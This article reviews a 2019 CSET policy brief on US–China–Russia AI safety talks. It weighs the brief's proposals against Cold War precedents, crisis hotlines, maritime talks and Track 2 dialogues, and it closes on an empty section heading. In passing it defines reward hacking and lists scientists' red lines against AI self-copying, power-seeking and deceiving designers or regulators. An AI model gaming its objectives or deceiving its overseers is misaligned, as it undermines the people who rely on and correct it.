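# The 2019 CSET Brief on AI Safety Among Great Powers, and How Its Lessons Have Fared in US–China Talks

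## What the 2019 brief argued and advised

*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* is a policy brief on how the United States might engage China and Russia on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in weapons and other military systems. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa B. Kania published it in December 2019 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University. They proposed joint measures, from shared definitions up to shared safety technology, and gave lessons on how to run talks. Official US–China talks on AI came only in 2024, so the advice can be fairly tested against later events.

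CSET was less than a year old at the time. By its own account in Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues' *Agile Alliances* (2020), it was founded in January 2019 to study the security impacts of new technologies and give policymakers nonpartisan analysis. Imbrie was a senior fellow who, according to the *Author Archive* of the defense news site Defense One, had served on the State Department's policy planning staff under President Obama. Kania was a research fellow whose subject, according to her CSET staff profile, *Elsa Kania*, is Chinese military innovation. In January 2020 the two restated their case in a short Defense One article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* (2020). The article leaves out some of the brief's lessons. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists eight in his summary of the brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers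 (Research Summary)* (2020).

US strategy had by then turned toward great-power rivalry. Imbrie and Kania cite the 2017 National Security Strategy for the change and note that American, Chinese and Russian leaders all treated AI as a technology that could decide national competitiveness. Talk of an "AI arms race" was common, and Kania had already objected to it in a 2018 article. The brief repeats the objection that the phrase misdescribes the competition, because machine learning is a family of techniques that can go into many military systems, not a weapon. The phrase may also make the competition worse.

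"AI safety" had a narrower meaning in this debate than it often has now. The worry was that a military system would break down in the field or that an enemy could trick it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organize such dialogues, focuses on catastrophic risk from highly advanced AI that does not do what its makers intend. That risk has little place in the 2019 argument.

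### Some terms from diplomacy and testing

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as academics or company researchers. Track 2 participants may have close contacts in government, but Guest and colleagues explain that they speak in a personal capacity. They can therefore propose ideas without committing a government to them, but nothing they agree on is binding.

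A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that does not limit weapons but makes states less likely to misread each other. These measures support strategic stability, in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis.

The brief refers throughout to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means checking that a system works as specified and is fit for its use. An image classifier can pass the first check but fail the second if it reaches its required accuracy on test pictures but is useless in fog. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has set rules for such checks on autonomous weapons since 2012. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, summarizes them in a chapter of its 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.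 Senior leaders must approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the military fields it, and a change to how the system operates triggers new tests.

### The case for talking without trust

The 2019 brief begins by arguing that machine learning systems can behave unpredictably outside the laboratory. Adversaries can also make them fail by corrupting their data, hacking them, or exploiting quirks in the algorithm. People who work alongside automated systems add risks of their own.

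Imbrie and Kania thought that competition might lead militaries seeking an advantage to field such systems while they were still unsafe or untested. They thought political and military leaders had at times shown more enthusiasm for AI than awareness of its risks. Bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing may slow adoption, they wrote, but this does not remove the danger of accidents or enemy interference.

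AI systems on opposing sides may interact in ways that neither side planned. Militaries also tend to judge each other's intentions and capabilities by the worst case, as Imbrie and Kania put it in the Defense One article, so one side can mistake a malfunction for an attack. A conflict may then grow although no government chose to enlarge it, which they call inadvertent escalation. Since every side would suffer from that, each has some interest in the others' systems working properly, even without goodwill. They go further and hold that talks matter most where trust is absent.

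Imbrie and Kania's example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, built to navigate by itself. According to a CNBC report on a US intelligence assessment, Russia planned to deploy it by 2027. The article opens by asking readers to imagine that the drone has strayed into another state's waters. The example shows how serious one navigation error could be, but it is a thought experiment about a weapon that Russia had not yet deployed. There is better evidence that militaries rush systems into use. NSCAI found that Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles, with limited autonomous functions, into combat in Syria. Imbrie and Kania supported the last step of their argument, from malfunction to escalation, with reasoning but cited no case in which an AI system had set off a crisis.

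They also concede that cooperation on safety may help a rival field AI-enabled systems "more quickly and effectively," because research that makes machine learning more reliable also makes the weapons that use it more reliable. They write that any collaboration would have to balance the benefits against this serious drawback, but they give no formula for doing so.

The trade-off depends heavily on how sensitive each country is to safety and reliability when it fields weapons, a question the brief left outside its scope. If a military holds a new system back until it passes demanding tests, help with safety engineering lets it field the weapon sooner. If the military would have fielded the system anyway, the same help only makes the weapon fail less often. So the fear of speeding up a rival applies most to careful rivals, while the fear of accidents applies most to careless ones, who also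 have the least reason to discuss testing standards. Without some estimate of which kind of rival China or Russia is, the trade-off is hard to settle even in principle.

In its 2021 report, NSCAI judged that Russia had a history of deploying risky and under-tested weapons, and that there was little evidence of Chinese or Russian procedures as rigorous as the American ones. The second judgment rests partly on the fact that neither country had published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but outsiders can't tell from this whether such procedures are secret or missing. The commission itself wrote that the Chinese and Russian processes are secret "if they exist at all."

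Imbrie and Kania described the trade-off for AI safety as a whole, which makes it look more like a single yes-or-no choice than it is. Later work has tried to make it more manageable by breaking it down by topic. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) separates technical from nontechnical engagement and finds the nontechnical kind less likely to speed up Chinese AI. Its examples of nontechnical engagement include frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a system's behavior calls for greater concern, and practical lessons from running a government safety institute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on technical topics and checks each proposed area of cooperation against them.

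### The measures, from modest to ambitious

Imbrie and Kania wanted to begin with a list of common definitions, because American and Chinese officials can both say "AI safety" and mean different things. In their account, the Chinese approach covers the reliability and "controllability" of systems but also effects on social stability, which they distinguish from the concerns of democratic governments. The list would not commit either side to anything, but it would at least show where the two delegations were using the same terms differently.

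Next, according to Gupta, the brief proposed that each side translate and interpret the other's research, with the joint US–Soviet Apollo–Soyuz space mission as the precedent for science as diplomacy. The Defense One article adds joint reviews of existing literature and best practices, and research collaboration on selected civilian topics such as standards for verifying and validating self-driving vehicles. A civilian topic is a sensible first project because it raises a similar engineering question to the military one, whether a machine behaves safely in conditions its designers did not list, but the secrets at stake are commercial.

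The next step was Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogue on specific technical problems, and the article names several:

- Reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.
- Robustness to shifts in context, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training.
- Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose actions are too many or too complicated for people to check one by one.
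- Procedures for verification and validation.

None of these topics is specific to weapons, and academic researchers already published on them openly, so discussing them carries less risk of giving something away. For the same reason, the two sides may have a good conversation about reward hacking without either learning anything about how the other's navy tests its drones.

Imbrie and Kania asked governments to support common standards for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI, including systems on which lives depend, and to step in where the market would not produce them. The subject would move into security dialogues and meetings between militaries only later. Gupta's summary suggests those meetings might cover whether a system can tell military from civilian targets, how much confidence its results deserve, and how each country weighs false positives against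 false negatives. A warning system tuned never to miss an attack will raise more false alarms than one tuned to avoid them, and a country that knows how its rival has made this tradeoff can better predict the rival's behavior in a crisis. Gupta also mentions an "Open Skies" for AI, named after the treaty that allowed observation flights over other members' territory, but says little about what inspectors would examine in software.

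The brief's more ambitious proposal was to add AI to the existing US–China and US–Russia strategic dialogues on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. This suited Russia better than China. Washington and Moscow had a Strategic Security Dialogue that had already begun to take up emerging technologies. NSCAI wrote in 2021 that the United States had no equivalent with China, which had for nearly a decade resisted American attempts to set one up. The proposal therefore required first creating such a dialogue with China, the country that now matters most in AI.

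If the earlier steps worked, Imbrie and Kania wrote, the powers could move on to transferring safety technology itself and open channels for sharing AI research that makes unintentional use of weapons less likely. They suggested failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms. Their model was the US offer during the Cold War to share permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They accepted that the exchange could be one-sided and proposed starting with small exchanges to find out whether it would be.

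NSCAI liked the general idea and recommended research on safeguards that the United States might share with Russia and China, but in an endnote it doubted that AI has anything like a permissive action link. The lock was easy to share because it makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive. A supervisory algorithm that catches an AI system's mistakes probably also makes the system perform better. The same trade-off therefore applies here, and it is sharpest for the measure that would do most to prevent accidents.

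### The lessons

Besides measures to discuss, the brief offers lessons on how to hold the talks. Each lesson addresses a particular way that dialogues go wrong.

| Lesson | Problem it answers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Start small | Rivals lack the trust to take on large issues at once | Gupta |
| Choose the right participants | One fixed guest list does not suit every stage of a conversation | Gupta; Defense One article |
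| Insist on reciprocity | One side gives information and the other only collects it | Gupta; Defense One article |
| Guard against leakage and spying | Meetings can expose technology, and participants are targets for intelligence services | Gupta; Defense One article |
| Make Track 2 regular and measure it | One-off events are hard to justify and leave no record of results | Gupta; in part the Defense One article |
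| Link Track 2 to Track 1 | Experts' ideas never reach officials, and experts do not know what officials need | Gupta; Defense One article |
| Use multilateral forums when bilateral talks stall | Two governments get stuck on points of friction between them | Gupta |
| Raise hard issues openly | Officials drop awkward subjects to protect other goals | Gupta; Defense One article |

The hard issue Imbrie and Kania had in mind was human rights. They wrote that dialogues on AI ethics and safety in China need to address the government's use of AI for censorship and surveillance, including facial recognition aimed at Uighurs in Xinjiang. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to start small. An organizer who opens with a tractable topic like testing standards and then raises Xinjiang may lose cooperation on standards. Gupta's version eases the conflict somewhat by having the unofficial tracks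 discuss what officials avoid. But the closer the link between Track 2 and Track 1, the less unofficial Track 2 becomes, and the harder it is for a Chinese academic to speak freely there.

Reciprocity also conflicts with protection against leakage, because each side wants the other to disclose more and has good reason to disclose less itself. The article's modest practical advice for American participants is to take reasonable precautions, above all with personal cybersecurity.

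In their lesson on linking the tracks, Imbrie and Kania wrote that no single clearinghouse in the State Department, the Defense Department or elsewhere in the US government appeared to monitor these dialogues, so officials might not know which unofficial meetings were taking place or which of them bore on official business. They therefore recommended coordinating across dialogues, with meetings between government and non-government participants throughout the process. A broader version of the problem remained in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine US bodies or pairs of bodies that could contribute to governing the most capable AI models, and finds that none of them is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China.

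The basis for the lessons is less clear. The Cold War cases, Apollo–Soyuz and permissive action links, support particular measures rather than the lessons. The article attributes the lessons only to "past experiences," and Gupta ties none of them to a specific negotiation. They seem to come from unofficial dialogues more than treaty negotiations, since guest lists, personal cybersecurity and the need to justify the next meeting are an organizer's concerns. If so, they are practitioners' advice, plausible and sometimes close to common sense, and they can be tested separately against the arms-control record.

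### Influence on policy

No known government document credits the brief with a change in policy. The closest sign of influence is in NSCAI's work. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Imbrie and Kania among several dozen outside contributors to the final report but does not describe their contributions. The report's chapter on autonomous weapons also recommends much of what the brief had. The commission wanted the United States to discuss AI in the Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia, create a similar dialogue with China, press both countries on rigorous TEVV, and then work toward confidence-building measures.

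But the chapter's endnotes do not cite the brief, and other people were making similar proposals. For the idea of an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, the commission cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Kania also held an adjunct post. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that the chapter's warning about escalation echoes what arms control experts told commission representatives at a meeting in November 2020. Imbrie and Kania may well have helped shape the commission's thinking, but the overlap in recommendations is weak evidence of that because so many of the people involved were reading and advising one another.

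## Evidence from earlier arms control and crisis channels

The brief's Cold War precedents are permissive action links, Apollo–Soyuz and, according to Gupta's summary, Open Skies. Each required one superpower to show the other something it would normally have kept to itself. The later US–China arrangements required much less, mostly attending meetings and answering the phone, but even that proved difficult.

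### Sharing technology with a rival

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks designed to prevent unauthorized use. It wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks because an unauthorized Soviet launch would be as deadly for Americans as an authorized one. American officials therefore told the Soviets about the idea, but kept the engineering secret. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

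The United States shared less with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges on nuclear security in the 1990s, but Washington did not hand over its lock technology, and the exchanges ended amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. The advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead, so fully explaining a lock reveals something about the warhead too. This supports the brief's warning about leakage. RAND also concludes from the case that earlier contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. It considers incident reporting one of the safer, nontechnical subjects for AI talks.

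The Soviet case applies only partly to AI. An American company could explain that it uses one model to monitor another without giving away either model, much as McNaughton explained the locks. But researchers already publish such ideas, so if Chinese developers lack anything, it is probably practical detail, the kind the United States withheld in the 1960s.

Apollo–Soyuz went further, because the engineers had to build something together. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement in May 1972, and an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. Apollo's crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure and Soyuz's crew breathed something close to ordinary air, so the engineers needed a docking mechanism that fitted both craft and an airlock between them. Each side had to tell the other a good deal about how its spacecraft worked and how it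 could fail.

The 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission succeeded, but the next such docking came only in 1995, when an American space shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a descendant of the same mechanism. The project is good evidence that engineers from rival states can meet a common technical standard when both governments want a public success, but poor evidence that such cooperation spreads to security, since détente collapsed within five years. Success was also easy to judge, because the two craft would either dock or fail to. A joint standard for testing AI would have no test that clear, and two governments could both claim to meet it while doing quite different things.

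### Open Skies and unequal gains

President Eisenhower made the first Open Skies proposal at the Geneva summit on July 21, 1955. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea at dinner that evening, and the Soviet government officially refused two weeks later.

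In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the US research organization CNA, McDonnell (2023) attributes the failure of Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal partly to the fact that it would have benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union. The Soviets already knew where most American bases were, while the Americans knew little about the Soviet interior. The day before he made the proposal, Eisenhower told the British that the United States would lose nothing by the exchange, and his military would have used the photographs for nuclear targeting. The plan also exempted America's NATO allies from overflights.

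The other cause was the desire for quick propaganda wins. At lunch on July 20, Eisenhower got Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister, to agree in principle to inspections of large installations, but did not mention aircraft. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower was probably maneuvering the Soviets into rejecting a plan they had seemed to favor, although he would sincerely have welcomed their agreement. Verification was not the obstacle, since everyone would have known if a flight was refused.

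Eisenhower's terms were reciprocal, but Khrushchev rejected them because the same duties would have put his side at a greater disadvantage. This complicates the brief's advice to insist on reciprocity. Mutual visits to AI laboratories could fail in the same way, because the country that is behind would learn more. An organizer who wants a lasting exchange has to consider what each side would gain, which is harder to judge than whether the obligations match.

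The idea returned in a multilateral treaty in 1992. Members accepted short-notice flights by unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors, and any member could obtain the pictures. By then both Washington and Moscow had reconnaissance satellites, so the flights revealed much less than they would have in 1955. The treaty took ten years to enter into force. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, two years after Imbrie and Kania published their brief. McDonnell concludes from this history that an early failure can help bring about a later success, and that the success may not last.

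### The US–China maritime talks and the cyber commitment

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the United States and China signed in 1998, is the most durable precedent between the two countries and one of the least ambitious. Under it, officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it doesn't limit forces or provide for inspections. They hold two working group meetings and one plenary session a year, according to the South China Morning Post. Part of the agenda is to review how well the two sides have followed a separate set of rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

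Talks under the agreement stopped after a meeting in December 2021 and were called off in 2022 because of a dispute over high-level American contacts with Taiwan. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024. The head of the American delegation, Colonel Ian Francis, told reporters there that the agreement was his command's "primary means" of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster.

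The US and Chinese militaries have since kept their maritime safety talks on schedule. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington earlier in November. In Shanghai, the officers also discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

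Ships and aircraft from the two countries meet often, which helps sustain the talks by giving officers on both sides a practical use for them. But China Military Online also describes the Shanghai meeting as carrying out a consensus between the two presidents, and that support can be withdrawn, as it was in 2022. Starting small did not protect the talks from a crisis over Taiwan, but it may have made them easier to restart, since neither government had to give anything up to return. It is unclear whether the talks make the sea safer. The Chinese accounts give no figures on dangerous encounters, and in 2001, three years after the signing, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island.

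The United States and China promised more in their 2015 cyber commitment, made during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. They agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The commitment did not cover ordinary espionage. It also made a violation depend on motive, so a government that hacked an engine manufacturer could say it was interested only in military engines. In a September 2026 article on the record of US–China talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel calls the commitment short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

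That may be a little harsh, since the security firm FireEye saw Chinese intrusions fall sharply around this time, although the fall began in 2014, before the promise. Still, any pledge not to use AI "maliciously" would raise the same problem of intent. A promise to notify the other side when a defined event occurs is easier to check, because they can at least see whether the notification came.

### Hotlines that went unanswered

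Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times, according to the online defense magazine War on the Rocks. The United States and China set up a presidential line in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008, but these have a much worse public record.

Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), list failures of US–China crisis channels. Calls on the presidential line went unanswered in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again after the 2001 collision. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China canceled several military dialogues. It never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, but they judge that the cancellations made it effectively unusable. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, Defense Secretary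 Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart over the link, but the Chinese military did not connect him. According to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, China's defense ministry explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

Technical trouble does not explain this pattern. American officials see a crisis line as a way to stop escalation once something has gone wrong. A commentary on China-US Focus describes a Chinese view that the United States should instead avoid provoking the crisis. On that view, a Chinese general who answers the phone is helping Washington manage a crisis it caused, and not answering is a way to register displeasure.

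Sceptics infer that an AI hotline would fare no better than earlier channels. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), an analysis of the first official talks, judged an AI incidents hotline to be "of questionable value" for this reason. Americans who have negotiated with China tend to be pessimistic about AI talks more generally. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible topics, and they gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues were more hopeful on nearly every topic. The groups are tiny and Kimmel found most participants through personal contacts, so the survey mainly shows that experience of official talks is associated with lower expectations.

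The sceptics' inference is sound for incidents that Beijing blames on Washington, as it did in all four cases, but weaker for others. An article in Lawfare points out that governments classify most crisis communications and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. A call that calmed a dispute may never become public, while an unanswered one makes the news, so the public record probably understates how much hotlines help. Some of their defects can also be fixed. For example, the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would make it useless in a fast-moving AI incident even if China were eager to talk.

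### A standing dialogue in place of a hotline

In September 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, in which Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum modeled on the maritime talks, with a narrow scope and regular meetings. They argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a forum if each sees some practical or strategic value in it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for an incident alert channel that same month.

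Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. Consult afterwards and review what happened.

If criminals used an AI agent to break into power companies in both countries, officials who had worked through the first three functions would already have a common name for the event and know whom to contact. The review would give them a reason to meet again afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials and of industry and cybersecurity representatives, covering both military and civilian matters. The two governments would phase in the arrangement.

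Elmgren and Koh's earlier design for a notification channel is more specific about who would run it and what it would carry. They want it to be voluntary and limited to technical facts, with no discussion of blame. One option is for the State Department to run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with support from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because military channels are especially exposed to political shocks. Incidents that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. Elmgren worked on both proposals, so the agreement between them is not independent support.

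The design addresses much of the sceptics' case, since most of its work would take place in calm periods and would be useful even if a later call went unanswered. But it shares some weaknesses with the maritime talks it is modelled on, which went more than two years without a meeting. Civilian hosts may also offer limited protection against suspension. Kimmel notes that in 2022 China suspended climate and law enforcement talks along with the military ones. Officials also often can't tell at the start whether an incident is a shared problem or an attack, so they would have to decide whether to use the channel before they knew if it was meant for that case.

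Military AI is the hardest part. Godek and Elmgren would handle military AI issues in the physical world through adapted versions of existing defense channels, including the Defense Telephone Link that failed in 2023. Those channels might face cases like one from earlier in 2026, when US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. An analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons. A notification procedure would hardly have helped, because the Americans did not know they had an AI incident to report until someone caught the mistake, and a call to Beijing would also have warned the ship. If US forces had boarded,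 a channel could have helped persuade China that the cause was an error, but past calls have gone unanswered at that stage.

### How far the analogies reach

This evidence comes from a small number of cases that were not chosen at random. Apollo–Soyuz and permissive action links are famous partly because they went well. McDonnell chose more carefully and deliberately included failures, but he studied only three episodes, all from the 1950s and 1960s. He asked seven questions about each and concluded that the main causes were three factors that reliably matched success or failure. With so few episodes, a factor can match by chance, so his findings are better used as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

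Great powers also see a rival's progress in AI less clearly than its progress in nuclear weapons, which the Modern War Institute at West Point names as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy. A missile silo stays in place, and a satellite can photograph it. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and the chips that run a chatbot can also run a targeting system. An "Open Skies" flight over a data center would show its size and cooling equipment but not what it was computing.

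Even nuclear agreements became fragile when verification was in doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. American scientists at first expected seismographs to detect cheating with few on-site inspections. Later research suggested that explosions were easier to hide than they had thought, so the United States wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. Tension over Berlin was also rising, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Methods for inspecting AI are less mature than seismology was then, and an agreement that depended on them could fail in the same way.

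That favors arrangements that need no inspection. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments like those in arms control. The maritime agreement is a closer precedent for such talks than any of the Cold War cases, though it too deals with ships and aircraft that both sides can see.

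## Evidence from unofficial expert dialogues

Unofficial US–China talks on AI began years before the official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing held the first round of their Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, two months before Imbrie and Kania published their brief. The dialogue was still running in 2026, so it is the best available test of the brief's advice to make Track 2 talks regular, measure their results and link them to official (Track 1) talks.

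### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

By January 2025 the two teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. That month, members of both teams described the work in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, led an American team that included specialists in AI and wargaming. The Tsinghua center drew on more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom came to every meeting. Two private funders, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, paid for the dialogue.

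The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos explaining how it understood various topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If each military believes the other doesn't understand these failures and will field unsafe systems anyway, both have a reason to cut corners. The memos made that belief less plausible.

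The teams also found that they lacked shared definitions, so they built a glossary. They discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", in Munich in February 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a 2024 commentary by Kahl and Ryan Hass, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write joint ones. They released the glossary that August. Imbrie and Kania had proposed a list of common definitions as the easiest first step, but this step took these teams almost five years. The Chinese side was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

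Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about AI accidents in which players could not tell whose accident it was. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

A separate Track 2 series on military AI used a similar method. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, from May 2024, describes a role-play in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. The players realized that nobody would believe it was an accident. According to a former US official who took part, this persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough, and the group then drafted guidelines for testing and investigating accidents.

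The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have limits. When a reporter at the webinar asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, nobody on the panel answered at first. Schneider then said none of them could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies while China had not. Qian Xiao, who has taken part for Tsinghua from the start, thought that the talks had met their original aim of building understanding among the experts, but that US–China rivalry had limited their progress and new sanctions made meetings harder.

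### What reached the two governments

The participants' largest claim is that years of quiet Track 2 dialogue made possible the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in Track 2 talks on military AI, made this claim in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). A participant in the Thailand series made a similar claim about the leaders' 2023 decision to hold official AI talks.

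These are the judgments of people assessing their own work. Hass and Kahl reported in their commentary, months before the leaders met, that the two teams agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. This supports the order of events, but it doesn't show that the experts' agreement led to the leaders' agreement. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it didn't need a Track 2 dialogue to reach that position. The experts may have helped persuade China, but no Chinese official is known to have said so.

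Sarah Beran is a better witness, because she was one of the officials these dialogues are meant to inform. She was the top China official on the National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. She told NPR that the administration "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how those talks might resume, then negotiated through formal channels. Beran is about to lead an organization that runs Track 2 dialogues, and her example isn't about AI. But it shows a government using unofficial dialogues to support official talks, with officials passing ideas to the experts, a direction that Imbrie and Kania said less about.

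The link between unofficial dialogues and government depends largely on personal contacts. The American team in the Thailand series saw Pentagon officials before the meeting and planned to see them again afterward, and one member described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer." In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast about the dialogue's first seven years, R. David Edelman of MIT argues that experts can explore ideas because governments keep "total deniability" about the results. This also makes influence very hard to prove, since an official who adopts an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

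Some talks involve government more directly. In August 2026, Chinese agencies joined the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing for the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

According to an analysis on China-US Focus, unofficial talks are most productive when they deal with practical matters, such as terminology and simulated crises, rather than principles. That fits what participants say about their sessions. But the result they are proudest of, human control of nuclear weapons, is a principle. Perhaps practical exercises lead experts to trust each other's principles, or perhaps leaders find principles easier to sign.

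### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West to discuss catastrophic risk from very advanced AI. They met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025, and issued a statement each time.

In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross, in what became IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. No AI system should be able to:

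- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds that frontier model developers should have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

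The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day in Beijing. The officials "expressed enthusiasm," according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organizers' side. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, the idea was poorly received in China, NPR reported. Agreement among scientists on what would be dangerous evidently does not ensure that their governments and companies will accept restraint.

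### Regular, but hardly measured

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Several meet regularly. A dialogue on the digital economy, run by Beran's future employer and the China-U.S. Green Fund, held its eighth round in October 2025. It issued a joint text with a list of delegates, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Practice has thus largely followed the brief's advice on regularity.

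No public evaluation seems to have tested whether the dialogues help each side understand the other better. Counting rounds, glossaries and joint statements doesn't measure that. Organizers could easily start by asking each team to predict the other's choices before and after a simulated crisis, then checking whether the predictions improve. The guide for organizers by Guest and colleagues sensibly draws on comparable events, earlier writing on Track 2 and their own experience, but these sources can't establish which practices work best. Any measure would also have to cover several years. Hass says in the Brookings podcast that progress has been "very jagged," with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden gains. A funder who judged the dialogue by one bad round might have ended it too early.

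Coordination also remains weak. Imbrie and Kania complained in 2019 that no single office in Washington seemed to keep track of these dialogues, and in 2026 the available count of them came from a private organization in Beijing. Individual teams brief officials, but the organizers of one dialogue don't learn from those briefings what another has already settled. Kimmel was still urging both governments to get closer to the unofficial AI talks and to tell the safety experts which gaps in their knowledge to fill.

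### Spying and leakage

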